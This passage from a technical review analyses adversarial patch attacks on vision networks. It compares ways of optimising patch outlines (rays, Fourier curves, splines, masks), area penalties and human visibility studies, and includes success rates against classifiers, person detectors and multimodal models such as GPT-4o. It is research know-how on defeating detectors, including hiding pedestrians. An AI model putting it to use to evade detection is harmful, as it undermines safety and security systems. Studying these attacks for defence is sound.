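| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.9% | 25.4% |

The gains over a square of equal or larger area are small, between 1.2 and 2.9 percentage points, but they appear on all four models. They may understate what a white-box attacker could gain, because the program optimised the mask on other, openly available networks before trying it on these models. In addition, the texture could differ from the photograph by at most 16 brightness levels out of 255, whereas an ordinary patch has no such limit.

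Against GPT-4o, an adapted version of DAPatch succeeded on only 1.9 per cent of images, while the fixed square reached 37.9 per cent. Nearly all of the shrinking mask's advantage over DAPatch must therefore come from parts of the attack other than the shape search, such as the loss that guides the texture.

### Outlines made of waves

A Fourier outline describes the boundary itself and leaves the pixels to follow. Wang and colleagues imagine a point that travels once round the outline as a variable t runs from 0 to 2π. They write the point's position as a complex number, whose two parts are its horizontal and vertical coordinates, f(t) and g(t):

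F(t) = f(t) + i · g(t) = Σ c_k e^(ikt), with k running from −K to K

Each term in the sum is a point moving round a circle at a steady speed. It completes k turns each time the outline is traced once, anticlockwise if k is positive and clockwise if it is negative. The coefficient c_k sets the size of the circle and the starting angle. The term c₀ is fixed and sets the patch's position. The terms with k = 1 and k = −1 together draw an ellipse, and the higher terms, or harmonics, add progressively finer bumps and dents.

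The highest harmonic, K, limits how detailed the outline can be. Wang and colleagues describe a shape with K = 25 as having 51 parameters, but each is a complex number with two parts, so the optimiser adjusts 102 real numbers. Yong and colleagues use K = 6 for their infrared patches, which gives 26 real numbers, fewer than the 36 rays of DAPatch. Even with so few numbers, the outline need not be star-shaped. With enough harmonics, it can approximate any closed curve as closely as required.

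Lengthening one of DAPatch's rays moves a small part of the boundary, while changing one Fourier coefficient moves all of it. Changing c₀ slides the whole patch across the image, so the search can use the gradient to improve the position directly, whereas DAPatch can shift its patch only by reshaping it.

#### From the curve to a mask

To decide which pixels lie inside the curve, Wang and colleagues compute a winding number, which counts how many times the curve goes round a given pixel. Imagine standing on the pixel and turning to keep the moving point in view. If the pixel is inside a simple curve, you make one full turn. If it is outside, you turn one way and then back again, and finish with no net turn. For a pixel at (x₀, y₀), the number of turns is

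W = (1/2π) ∫ [(f − x₀) · g′ − (g − y₀) · f′] / [(f − x₀)² + (g − y₀)²] dt

where t runs from 0 to 2π, and f′ and g′ are the speeds at which the two coordinates change.

A circle provides a simple check. If c₁ is a radius r and all other coefficients are zero, then f = r cos t and g = r sin t. At the centre of the circle, the top and bottom of the fraction both equal r², so the fraction is 1 all the way round. The integral is therefore 2π and W is 1, the correct value for a point inside the shape. For a pixel outside the circle, the positive and negative contributions cancel and W is 0.

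The exact winding number has the same defect as a hard mask. In practice, the program replaces the integral with a sum over N points on the curve, and this approximation softens the edge. For a circle, and for a pixel in a direction midway between two of those points, the sum works out as

W = 1 / (1 + ρ^N)

where ρ is the pixel's distance from the centre divided by the radius. With 200 points, W is 0.88 when ρ is 0.99 and 0.12 when ρ is 1.01. DAPatch's softened mask gives the same values at the same ratios when λ is −100. The number of sample points thus plays the same role as λ, with more points giving a sharper edge. The example code from Yong and colleagues uses 1,000 points, which makes the edge of a circle about five times as sharp as DAPatch's.

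The curve may also cross itself. In a figure of eight, the point travels anticlockwise round one loop and clockwise round the other, so W is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. Where loops overlap, W can reach 2. The program therefore takes the absolute value of W and caps it at 1, which fills both loops. Yong and colleagues argue that a single closed curve guarantees a patch that somebody can make. This is true if the curve doesn't cross itself, but the two halves of a figure of eight meet only at a point and would separate when cut out.

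#### Limits on fine detail

Without restrictions, the higher harmonics can produce spikes and tangled loops. Wang and colleagues add a penalty to the loss when either of two limits is broken:

- The sizes of c₁ and c₋₁ together must be at least λ times the sizes of all the higher coefficients together, with λ = 2 as an example.
- No single higher coefficient may exceed a fraction γ of the sizes of c₁ and c₋₁ together, with γ = 0.25 as an example.

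This λ is unrelated to the λ in DAPatch. For a patch based on a circle with a radius of 20 pixels, the example values limit the boundary shift to 5 pixels for each higher harmonic and 10 pixels for all of them together. Within these limits, the outline stays between 10 and 30 pixels from the centre. This removes much of the theoretical freedom of a Fourier outline, although the limits are enforced by a penalty, so the optimiser can exceed them if the attack gains enough.

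Yong and colleagues keep only the second limit. With K = 6 there are ten higher coefficients, so at a γ of 0.25 their sum could reach 2.5 times the basic ellipse, which is five times what the first limit would permit. In their tests, the penalty produced much simpler shapes and sometimes helped the search finish sooner.

In Yong and colleagues' tests against an infrared detector, adding harmonics made the patch more effective up to K = 6 but changed little after that. The patch lowered the detector's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.32 with K = 3, 0.51 with K = 4, 0.72 with K = 6, 0.70 with K = 8 and 0.78 with K = 10. When Wang and colleagues used Fourier outlines to find the part of an image that a classifier relies on, shapes with K = 8 sometimes crossed themselves or grew thin tails into the background. They suggest fixing the broad shape first and then adding fine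 detail.

Both groups used patches of a single colour or temperature, so they tested the outline without a texture. Wang and colleagues mention optimising shape and colour together as a possible next step. This would be mathematically possible, since their mask could replace the ray-based mask in the patch equation.

### Searching by trial and error

Wei and colleagues designed a cross-modal patch, which has to hide a person from an ordinary camera and an infrared camera at the same time. They assumed a black-box attacker, who cannot compute gradients. They placed anchor points around the patch and joined them with a spline, a smooth curve that passes through each point in turn. They used a centripetal Catmull–Rom spline, which cannot form a loop or a sharp corner between two neighbouring anchors.

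They searched for good anchor positions by differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate shapes over many generations. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the work, gives the settings. The search starts with 30 circles. To create a new candidate, the program takes the difference between the coordinates of two shapes, multiplies it by 0.6 and adds it to the coordinates of a third. It then tests the candidate on both detectors and keeps it if it scores better than the shape it would replace. The score depends on whichever detector the candidate has fooled less, so a shape that fools only one scores poorly.

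Over 200 generations, the program tries about 6,000 candidates for a single scene, whereas DAPatch takes 100 gradient steps. Increasing the population from 20 to 30 raised the success rate by 6.7 percentage points, but doubling it to 60 added only 2.5. The longer version also searches over the coordinates of the patch's centre, so that the whole shape can move. Because the search doesn't use gradients, this requires only two more numbers and no new mathematics.

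Unlike the end of a ray, an anchor can move sideways as well as in and out, but only within a fixed sector. Wei and colleagues divide the area around the centre into equal sectors, one for each anchor, to stop the outline from crossing itself. The anchors therefore stay in order around the centre, and straight lines between them would form a star-shaped polygon, as in DAPatch. The spline rounds off the corners but cannot turn this polygon into a hook or a spiral. It mainly makes the outline smoother, so the patch is easier to cut out.

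The attack fooled both versions of the YOLOv3 detector at once for 73.3 per cent of the people tested, using two patches on each person.

In *PatchAttack*, Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) had already searched for shapes to use against image classifiers, also without gradients. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent makes a series of choices, receives a reward and learns which choices lead to higher rewards. In the simplest version, the agent places three grey rectangles on the image by choosing the coordinates of two opposite corners for each. These 12 choices determine the rectangles' positions, sizes and proportions. The reward rises as the classifier's probability for the correct label falls, and a penalty discourages large rectangles. A second version also lets the agent choose each rectangle's colour.

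Plain rectangles performed poorly in targeted attacks. Yang and colleagues reasoned that such rectangles can hide part of the image but cannot supply features of another object, so they built a library of 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. In the textured version, the agent chooses a texture, which part of it to copy and where to put it. These patches are squares of a fixed size, and the program adds them one at a time until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit.

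This version succeeded on more than 99 per cent of images, covering 3 per cent of the image in untargeted attacks and about 10 per cent on average in targeted ones. The agent could no longer choose the proportions of each patch, although several squares could still combine into an irregular area. The gain from adding texture evidently outweighed any loss from fixing the shape.

These attacks show that the claim by Chen and colleagues is too broad. Two years before DAPatch, Yang and colleagues varied the proportions of rectangles on classifier images, and they note that Fawzi and colleagues had done so even earlier with random sampling. A year before DAPatch, Zhu and colleagues used gradients to adjust the sizes and positions of patches along with their texture. But all three attacks used rectangles, and the only one that used gradients was against detectors. DAPatch differed by using gradients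 to give a single, connected patch a free-form outline in an attack on a classifier.

### Four descriptions against one detector

The methods differ in how many numbers the search must adjust and in what prevents the patch from falling apart:

| Description | Adjustable numbers for the shape | Possible shapes | Does the search use gradients? | What holds the patch together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
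| Rays, one anchor | 36 | Star-shaped polygons | Yes | The fixed centre |
| Soft rectangles | 50 | Combinations of upright rectangles | Yes | Nothing |
| Pixel mask | One per pixel | Any | Yes | A term in the loss |
| Shrinking mask | One per pixel | Almost any within the starting region | Yes, as a guide | Deletion of small pieces |
| Fourier outline, K = 6 | 26 | Closed curves with limited detail | Yes | A single curve, if it does not cross itself |
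| Spline | Two per anchor | Nearly star-shaped, with smooth edges | No | A separate sector for each anchor |
| Plain grey rectangles | 12 | Combinations of three upright rectangles | No | Nothing |

Yong and colleagues' infrared test of DAPatch was part of a larger comparison published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They tried to hide people from a version of YOLOv3 using patches whose shapes were described by rays, a pixel mask, a spline or a Fourier outline. The test covered about 120 pedestrians whom the detector normally recognised with very high confidence.

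A detector reports a person only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, so an attack succeeds if it lowers the confidence below that threshold. A threshold of 0.8 makes this easy, since lowering the confidence to 0.79 is enough. Yong and colleagues measured success over the whole range of thresholds. The spline method succeeded about 95 per cent of the time at a threshold of 0.8 but only 10 per cent at 0.6, so for most people the patch had lowered the detector's confidence to between those two values. The pixel mask's success rate also depended heavily on the threshold. The Fourier outline had the highest success rate at every threshold.

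The pixel mask also produced visibly scattered shapes in this test, despite its aggregation term. The term scores each pixel's immediate surroundings but not whether the clumps connect, which is consistent with the scattering.

The comparison was uneven. The Fourier outline had up to 1,000 optimisation steps for each image, the rays 500 and the pixel mask 100. Yong and colleagues took most of the competing methods' settings from the original papers, where they had been chosen for different detectors, images and goals. They also did not equalise the patches' areas, because the methods have no setting that fixes the final size exactly. The Fourier patches covered an average of 11.7 per cent of the box around the person, which Yong and colleagues call highly competitive.

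The spline was also the only one of the four methods that searched without gradients, so its poor result could be due to the curve, the search or both. A spline could be searched with gradients if its edge were softened, as Chen and colleagues did with their polygon. The comparison between rays and Fourier outlines is fairer because both used gradients, but the Fourier outline had twice as many steps.

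Yong and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, because four of the five had written the 2025 paper that introduced these Fourier outlines, and they were testing their own method against reproductions of other people's methods. The ranking applies only to patches without texture on an infrared detector. On a classifier, where the attacker can also choose the texture, a slightly worse outline may weaken the attack much less.

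## How is the patch's area kept small, and does a small patch go unnoticed?

A patch with a fixed outline has a fixed area, but an attack that optimises the outline needs a way to stop the patch growing. Since the attacker can always leave some pixels of a larger patch unchanged, extra area never weakens the best possible attack and usually strengthens it. When Chen and colleagues removed the area limit from DAPatch, the optimiser kept enlarging the patch.

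### Penalties and thresholds

DAPatch uses the cross-entropy loss alone until the patch exceeds its area budget. Above the budget, it adds a penalty of β times the mean of the mask, which is the share of the image that the patch covers. The weight β sets how much more effective the attack must be to justify that area.

Chen and colleagues found that a β of 10 was too weak to control the area, while large values held it near the budget, and they settled on 200. A rough calculation shows why. For a circular patch covering 2 per cent of the image, lengthening one of the 36 rays by 1 pixel adds about 3 pixels to the patch. The penalty for this is about 0.0006 when β is 10 and 0.012 when β is 200. A 1,000-pixel patch that cuts the probability of the correct label from 97 to 1 per cent raises the loss by about 4.6, an average of 0.014 for every 3 pixels. That is more than 20 times the penalty when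 β is 10, but about the same as the penalty when β is 200.

Once β was large, increasing it further made little difference to the area or the success rate. DAPatch uses only the sign of the gradient, so once the penalty is strong enough to make a ray shrink, a larger β cannot make it shrink faster.

In their Fourier attack on infrared detectors, Yong and colleagues penalise area even when the patch is already small. Their loss adds together the detector's confidence, the mean of the mask, which measures the patch's area, and a penalty on spiky outlines. Once the confidence term falls below 0.1, the program sets it to zero and minimises only the other two, so the patch can shrink until the detector starts to find the person again. This produces roughly the smallest patch that works, whereas DAPatch produces the strongest patch it can find within a budget.

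A constant penalty makes the final size hard to predict. Wang and colleagues used one to find the smallest region of a photograph they could black out to change a classifier's label. The region covered 11.5 per cent of the image for a boxer dog and 26.2 per cent for a great white shark, far more than the usual limits on patch area.

Yong and colleagues therefore also confined the outline to a frame 0.6 times as wide and as tall as the box around the person, so the patch could cover at most 36 per cent of the box. Enlarging the frame from 0.2 to 0.6 times the box's dimensions increased the average drop in the detector's confidence from 0.20 to 0.72. Enlarging it to the full box increased the drop only to 0.78.

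Guo and colleagues' method shrinks the mask until its area is at or below a threshold, so no finished patch can exceed that limit. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack on object detectors that adapts the patch's size to each image, so its patches have no common size. Their median area is 8.3 per cent.

### The sign of the DAPatch penalty

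The equations in the DAPatch paper contain a sign error. At each step, the program moves the texture and the rays in the direction that increases the loss. Chen and colleagues nevertheless add the penalty when the patch is over budget:

L = L_adv + β · mean(M)

Increasing this loss enlarges the patch. The starting circle covers 2.01 per cent of the image, so with a 2 per cent area limit the penalty would apply from the first iteration. Each ray could then grow by 1 pixel in each of the 69 shape updates, which would increase the radius from 18 to 87 pixels and make the patch cover almost half the image.

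The method needs a minus sign:

L = L_adv − β · mean(M)

Minimising −L_adv + β · mean(M) would have the same effect. Yong and colleagues can add their penalty because they minimise their loss. The published DAPatch areas stay near or below their budgets, so the experiments almost certainly used the correct sign. The error matters mainly to anyone who implements the method from the printed equations.

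### Comparing patches at equal area

Even with the correct sign, the penalty is a soft limit. It applies only after the patch exceeds its budget, and each ray then moves by a whole pixel. For a circle at the 2 per cent budget, shortening every ray by 1 pixel reduces the area to 1.8 per cent, and lengthening every ray by 1 pixel raises it to 2.2 per cent. At the 0.5 per cent budget, the same steps give 0.4 and 0.6 per cent, a larger error relative to the patch's size. The outline stops changing at iteration 70, whatever its area, so the final area varies between images.

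In untargeted attacks with a 2 per cent budget, Chen and colleagues report average DAPatch areas of about 1.7 per cent on six ordinary networks and 2.003 per cent on a seventh, EfficientNet-b7. The fixed squares and circles covered 2.04 and 2.01 per cent respectively. DAPatch was therefore smaller than the fixed shapes on most networks, so extra area can't explain its higher success rates there. But they averaged the area over successful attacks only, so the size of the patches that failed is unknown.

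A fair comparison would use the same number of pixels for both patches on every image. When making the mask binary, the program could keep the pixels with the smallest ratio |CO|/|DO| until it reached exactly the set number. This would enlarge or shrink the outline without changing its form. Alternatively, each image could have a control patch, such as a circle, with as many pixels as the deformable patch for that image. In either case, the area figures should include patches from failed attacks.

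### Small patches with long edges

Yong and colleagues justify their area penalty partly by arguing that a smaller patch is stealthier. But area measures only the number of pixels, not their arrangement. A 32 × 32 square and an 8 × 128 strip both contain 1,024 pixels, but the square's perimeter is 128 pixels and the strip's is 272. The strip also stretches more than halfway across a 224-pixel image.

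Optimised outlines can spread over a wider region than their area suggests. One deformed patch in Chen and colleagues' paper covers 2.09 per cent of the image, but its convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains it, covers 6.18 per cent. Wang and colleagues note that the thin tails on some of their Fourier outlines have negligible area. A penalty on area therefore does little to remove these tails, even though a viewer may see them easily. A penalty on spikes or edge length would target them more directly.

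In *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, Shao (2023) argues that bright colours also make patches easy for people to spot, and so limits the patch's brightness. The attacks still worked well under this limit, which suggests that they do not need all the contrast that unrestricted optimisation produces.

### Hiding a larger patch

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, try to reduce visibility directly. Their invisible adversarial patch is a white-box, targeted attack on image classifiers. The patch is normally a square of 84 × 84 pixels, which covers 14 per cent of the image. This is seven times the 2 per cent budget common in work on patch shape.

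The program first chooses a position using two maps. One comes from Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the parts of an image that support a network's answer. The other estimates how sensitive a human viewer is to changes at each pixel:

Sens = 1/(σ + λ), where σ = √min(σ_x, σ_y)

Here σ_x and σ_y measure how much neighbouring pixels vary horizontally and vertically, and λ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Sensitivity is high in smooth sky and low in grass. A straight horizontal or vertical edge also counts as sensitive, because the pixels vary in only one direction and the formula takes the smaller of σ_x and σ_y. The program divides the first map by the second and looks for the square with the highest total. This favours places that are both important to the network and visually busy.

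The patch starts as a copy of the photograph beneath it. At each step, the program averages the gradient over the three colour channels, then changes each channel in proportion to its current value. A pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 might become 0.54, 0.36 and 0.18, which is darker but has the same hue. The program takes larger steps where the sensitivity is low, and the loss penalises visible changes.

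The attack made ResNet-50 label 99.5 per cent of images "toaster". Dutta and Zhang estimated visibility with automatic measures, including SSIM and LPIPS, that compare the patched region with the original. SSIM, which compares local structure and equals 1 for identical images, was 0.94 for IAP and 0.01 for a patch made by the method of Brown and colleagues. LPIPS, which compares images using the internal features of a neural network and is lower for more similar images, was 0.12 for IAP and 0.74 for the older patch.

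Most of the improvement came from the colour rule. On Swin-B, a transformer, replacing that rule with a standard optimiser lowered SSIM from 0.97 to 0.13 and raised the success rate only from 99.4 to 100 per cent. The penalty for visible changes had almost no effect. LPIPS was 0.111 without it and 0.108 at the best setting.

Dutta and Zhang also varied the size of the patch on Swin-B:

| Area | ASR | SSIM, patched region | LPIPS, whole image |
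|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72.2% | 0.640 | 0.014 |
| 4% | 90.7% | 0.784 | 0.014 |
| 6% | 94.2% | 0.854 | 0.013 |
| 8% | 97.3% | 0.896 | 0.012 |
| 10% | 98.1% | 0.920 | 0.011 |
| 12% | 99.0% | 0.934 | 0.011 |
| 14% | 99.4% | 0.970 | 0.010 |

Larger patches scored as less visible, although their area alone would suggest the opposite. The proposed explanation is that a larger patch can spread the necessary changes over more pixels. This inflates the regional score, which averages the change within the patch, but the whole-image score also improves slightly. The result applies to patches that must resemble the photograph beneath them. With an unrestricted texture, such as DAPatch's, extra area usually adds visible noise.

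One experiment replaced the square patch with a circle 84 pixels in diameter, covering 11 per cent of the image. The circle succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time on Swin-B, with a regional LPIPS of 0.085, compared with 99.4 per cent and 0.070 for the square covering 14 per cent. This shows that the method works with another shape. Because the circle was also smaller and its outline was fixed in advance, the experiment doesn't show whether a better outline would be harder to see.

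The method accepts any binary mask, so an attacker could combine it with a deformable outline. The area penalty could then weight each pixel by its sensitivity, so that covering a pixel of smooth sky would add more to the penalty than covering a pixel of grass.

### What human observers judged

Automatic scores are only a substitute for human observers. Dutta and Zhang showed 28 people with a background in machine learning 20 pairs of images, one clean and one altered. Half the altered images were made with IAP, and half with a patch attack that can change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels out of 255. Participants could say that the left image was altered, the right image was altered, both looked clean or both looked altered. They identified the altered image in 4.2 per cent of the IAP pairs and 94.5 per cent of the others. The main experiments used the same patch size for both attacks,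 and if this study did too, area cannot explain the difference.

This test measured whether people who were looking for an alteration could find it. The "both clean" option helps explain the low detection rate, since guessing between left and right would have been correct half the time. If forced to choose, participants might have detected fainter traces. The obvious alterations in the other pairs may also have made the IAP images look clean by comparison.

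Other studies asked about naturalness. For *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020), 130 people judged whether individual images looked "natural and realistic". They accepted 19.0 per cent of images with an ordinary adversarial patch and 80.7 per cent of those with a camouflaged attack. Three studies of detector patches used similar questions:

- In *CapGen* (2024), an ordinary adversarial patch scored 1.73 for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 7, a patch designed to match its surroundings scored 4.64, and common textures scored 5.86.
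- In *Patch of Invisibility* (2023), 40 people rated the naturalness of individual patches, also on a scale from 1 to 7.
- In *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), 114 people took part in a survey that included ranking sets of three patches from most to least natural.

None of these questions measures whether a passer-by would notice the patch, since a patch that looks natural, such as a dog printed on a T-shirt, can still catch the eye.

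Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, came closer to measuring what people notice by tracking where they looked. The 126 participants viewed simulated driving scenes, some with adversarial patterns on a vehicle, for 2.5 seconds each and then rated how natural each scene looked from 1 to 5. The attack rated most natural averaged 2.77, compared with 3.93 for unaltered scenes. People gave lower ratings when their gaze was more concentrated or rested more on the vehicle. But they knew they would be rating each image, so their gaze may not show what an unsuspecting driver would notice.

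Distance, viewing angle and lighting affected the ratings, and the right conditions made attacks look up to 35 per cent more natural. Switching between two backgrounds had no significant effect. This is compatible with the reasoning behind IAP, which depends on the texture directly beneath the patch rather than the scenery around the object.

Li and colleagues also surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks. Twenty claimed their attacks were natural or stealthy, but 11 of those reported no experiment to support the claim. Chen and colleagues report no test of deformable patches with human observers, so it is unknown whether people notice a DAPatch more or less readily than a square with the same number of pixels. Testing this would require comparing different outlines with the same area, texture method and background.

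## Can an outline fool a network without any texture?

Removing the texture is the most direct way to measure what an outline contributes. Chen and colleagues did this on ImageNet photographs by fixing every pixel inside the patch to white, so DAPatch could change only the lengths of its rays. Other groups have tested patches of a single colour or material on classifiers and detectors.

### White patches on photographs

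Each of 1,000 photographs received a patch at a random, fixed position. For comparison, Chen and colleagues placed plain white circles and squares on the photographs. They also took the convex hull of each optimised outline and filled it with white. Chen and colleagues give these results for ResNet-152:

| Area budget | ASR, plain shapes | ASR, optimised outline | Area of outline | ASR, convex hull | Area of hull |
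|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5–0.9% | 5.8% | 0.371% | 1.0% | 0.880% |
| 1% | 0.6–1.2% | 10.3% | 0.776% | 1.5% | 2.102% |
| 2% | 0.8–2.6% | 18.4% | 1.618% | 3.6% | 4.110% |
| 3% | 1.3–3.3% | 23.6% | 2.449% | 5.0% | 5.745% |
| 5% | 2.0–4.6% | 27.2% | 4.251% | 6.7% | 8.271% |

At the 3 per cent budget, the optimised outline changed the label of 236 images, while the slightly larger plain shapes changed 13 and 33. The smallest outlines, with about 186 pixels, did better than plain shapes 13 times their size. On the other two networks, at the 5 per cent budget, the outline succeeded on 35.7 per cent of images with MobileNet v2, compared with at most 10.2 per cent for the plain shapes, and on 27.2 per cent with ViT-B/16, compared with at most 2.7 per cent.

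An outline can fool a classifier without any texture, but it usually fails. At the 2 per cent budget, the white outline succeeded on 18.4 per cent of images, while an ordinary circle with an optimised texture succeeded on 91.2 per cent.

As in the textured tests, the average areas include only successful attacks, so at the 3 per cent budget they leave out 764 of the 1,000 patches.

The rows for the plain shapes also contain a mistake. Chen and colleagues list areas of 0.510 and 2.040 per cent for the circle, but these are the areas of squares with sides of 16 and 32 pixels, and the paper's other tables list them for square patches. Either the labels or the areas of the two shapes must have been swapped. The more successful plain shape was the square if the labels were swapped, or the circle if only the areas were. The main comparison holds either way, because both shapes failed on more than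 95 per cent of images with this network.

### What the convex hull rules out

A white patch might work simply by hiding part of the object. The patch's convex hull tests this, because it is the same colour and covers every pixel the patch covers, plus the gaps between the patch's arms. If hiding pixels were all that mattered, the hull should do at least as well as the patch.

The hull did much worse than the outline. At the 3 per cent budget, it covered more than twice the outline's area but succeeded on only 5.0 per cent of images. The outline must have changed the label on at least 186 photographs where the hull did not. The hull did about as well as a plain shape of its size, so filling in the gaps removed nearly all the advantage of the optimised outline. Position cannot explain the difference either, because the hull sits where the patch sat.

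The control rules out simple occlusion, but not selective occlusion. A patch might hide the parts of a photograph that support the correct label while leaving parts that support a different label visible between its arms, whereas the hull would hide both.

The control also does not show that the attack needs one particular outline. A dented patch has a longer edge and more corners than its hull, and perhaps any spiky white shape would confuse the network. To check this, Chen and colleagues would have needed to test unoptimised stars or splashes with the same area and a similar edge length.

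The comparison with circles and squares is weaker still, because the plain shapes were not optimised. The white circle had a fixed size and position, while DAPatch could adjust 36 ray lengths for each photograph using gradients from the network it was attacking. The gap between 3.3 and 23.6 per cent therefore combines the benefit of a free outline with the benefit of any optimisation. A fairer control would let the circle move, or let the square change its position and proportions.

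### Plain shapes that can move

*PatchAttack* comes close to that control, because Yang and colleagues searched for the best positions and sizes of their plain rectangles. On ResNet-50, three grey rectangles reduced accuracy from 72.8 per cent to zero while covering 6.57 per cent of the image on average. When the search also chose a colour for each rectangle, the average area fell to 5.41 per cent. Earlier random sampling by Fawzi and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.4 per cent but required covering 18.05 per cent of the image.

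Yang's and Chen's groups both attacked MobileNet v2. Three coloured rectangles covering an average of 4.11 per cent of the image reduced its accuracy to zero, while a single white outline covering 4.34 per cent succeeded on 35.7 per cent of images.

The rectangles had several advantages in this comparison. They could lie in three separate places, their colours could vary, and the search queried the network about 9,600 times per image, while DAPatch took at most 69 gradient steps. Their area was also an average, with no upper limit for any one image. MobileNet v2 misclassified 31.2 per cent of Yang and colleagues' photographs without a patch, so those may have needed almost no patch area. If they had no patch at all, the average area for the rest would be about 6 per cent.

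Even so, the result shows that a patch of one colour does not need a free-form outline to fool a classifier. Position, colour and the number of pieces may matter more than the outline. It is still unknown how well a single white rectangle would work if its position were optimised.

Moving the rectangles helped much less in targeted attacks. On ResNet-50, the coloured rectangles produced the chosen label on only 25.9 per cent of images, even though they covered 18.45 per cent of the area. Yang and colleagues pointed out that plain rectangles cannot supply features of another object. A more complicated outline, however, might resemble part of one.

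### Silhouettes on a black background

Wang and colleagues tested whether an outline alone can make a network assign a chosen label. They drew one white shape on a black image instead of a photograph, then adjusted the shape's Fourier coefficients until a network gave the image a chosen ImageNet label. They repeated this for all 1,000 labels on seven networks, five convolutional and two transformers.

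The shapes fooled the networks more often as K, the highest harmonic in the outline, increased. Once K passed 20, the networks gave the chosen label to more than 90 per cent of the shapes. The figure was above 96 per cent for most networks and about 90 per cent for Swin-B. In one example, raising K from 5 to 25 increased a network's confidence in the label "ice bear" from 1.14 to 98.86 per cent.

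People can easily recognise some of the shapes. The shape for "tench", a freshwater fish, looks like a fish, and the network's next-highest-ranked labels were other sea and river animals such as coho salmon and hammerhead shark. The shape for "golden retriever" is more abstract, with details that Wang and colleagues compare to ears and paws. The network gave it that label with 81.52 per cent confidence.

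These results are much stronger than those for ordinary silhouettes. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, showed a convolutional network, VGG-19, silhouettes of 40 animals and manufactured objects. They drew the same outlines in several ways and counted how often the correct label was among the network's five most probable answers:

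| How the outline was drawn | Correct label in top five |
|---|---|
| Solid black on white | 20 of 40 |
| Solid red on white | 9 of 40 |
| Filled with another object's texture | 8 of 40 |
| Solid white on black | 7 of 40 |
| As a line only | 3 of 40 |

Wang and colleagues also used white on black, the version that VGG-19 recognised in only 7 cases, and counted only the top answer as a success. Their optimised outlines must therefore give the networks something an ordinary silhouette lacks. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different labels and mostly different networks, but the gap is very large.

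The silhouettes show that an outline can add information as well as remove it. They are not patch attacks on photographs, though, for three reasons:

- A patch has to overcome the evidence for the correct label in the rest of the photograph. The black background provided no such evidence, and a classifier must always choose one of its labels.
- The silhouettes had no area budget. The loss rewarded the chosen label and penalised spiky outlines, but it did not penalise size.
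- White on black gives the strongest possible contrast along the whole outline. On a photograph, part of a white patch may lie over snow or sky, where its edge almost disappears.

The white DAPatch met all three difficulties, but Chen and colleagues tested it only in untargeted attacks. It is still unknown whether a small white outline on a photograph can make a classifier output a chosen label.

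Some evidence from detectors suggests that even a simple outline can resemble an object in a real scene. For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) designed 60 patches, half square and half circular, to make detectors report objects such as apples, cats and suitcases. When the detectors reported something else, they often mistook the square patches for kites and the circular ones for doughnuts. The outline was not tested alone, because all the patches had optimised textures, but those textures were not designed to look like kites or doughnuts.

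### Hiding the parts a network relies on

An outline can also work by hiding part of a photograph. Wang and colleagues searched for the smallest region to black out. For the great white shark, this region covered 26.17 per cent of the image, including the teeth and dorsal fin, and the network then classified the image as a hammerhead. For the boxer dog, the region was the face, which covered 11.49 per cent of the image, and the network classified the dog as a basenji, another breed.

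In both cases, the new label was a close relative of the old one, as one would expect when distinctive features are removed and the rest of the animal stays visible. White DAPatches succeeded on some images while covering less than 0.4 per cent of the area, far less than either region, so they probably do more than hide distinctive parts. Two examples are too few to show how much area a typical photograph would require.

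In the reverse experiment, Wang and colleagues kept a small region visible and blacked out everything else. A candle's flame and wick, which took up 1.68 per cent of the image, were enough for the network to recognise the candle. For one photograph of a tench, raising K from 1 to 8 reduced the area needed for recognition from 18.78 to 4.21 per cent.

Part of that reduction may come from the mask's outline. Wang and colleagues suspect that the more detailed masks grew thin tails because their shape had begun to suggest the label. If so, a mask meant to find the important parts of a photograph can add the outline of a new object to it.

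### Evidence from object detectors

The difference between plain and optimised shapes is larger for detectors. Wang and colleagues tried to hide a person from YOLOv3 by placing a solid white patch on them. A rectangle, an ellipse, a triangle and a star of similar area left the detector's confidence at 93.2 to 94.9 per cent, while an optimised Fourier outline reduced it to 15.9 per cent.

The star is a useful control because it has points and dents, unlike a circle or square. Its failure suggests that a long, spiky edge is not enough by itself. These figures appear to come from a single example, but the optimised outlines also worked on a set of 140 images and against two other detectors.

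In the cross-modal attack, Wei and colleagues kept the patches' positions and sizes fixed and changed only their shapes. The optimised shapes succeeded 73.33 per cent of the time. The paper reports an average of 5.23 per cent for five basic shapes, although the separate figures average 5.33. The circle did best at 15 per cent, and one of the two rectangles never succeeded. A shape that fooled only the visible-light detector or only the infrared detector counted as a failure, which made the basic shapes look weaker than they were.

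The success rate of the optimised patches rose to 83.33 per cent when they were also allowed to move. Position mattered even more in the infrared study by Wei and colleagues, where plain shapes worked only at the optimised location. Chen and colleagues always placed their white circles and squares at random, so the poor results for these shapes may be due as much to position as to shape.

### Shape, or a texture drawn with edges?

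A white patch has no texture of its own, because all its pixels are the same. But the network receives the whole image, in which the patch's white spikes alternate with strips of the photograph. If the spikes are narrow enough, the outline would create a texture of stripes.

In the infrared study, when Wei and colleagues optimised the mask for attack success alone, it became speckled like a QR code, so its "shape" was just a pattern of pixels.

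DAPatch has much less freedom, because 36 rays can form at most 18 spikes. The published averages do not reveal how spiky the white patches were. At the 3 per cent budget, the patch filled about 43 per cent of its hull, and very different stars could match both areas:

| | Five-pointed star | 18-pointed star |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from centre to points | 35 pixels | 31 pixels |
| Distance from centre to notches | 12 pixels | 13 pixels |
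| Length of edge | about 260 pixels | about 650 pixels |

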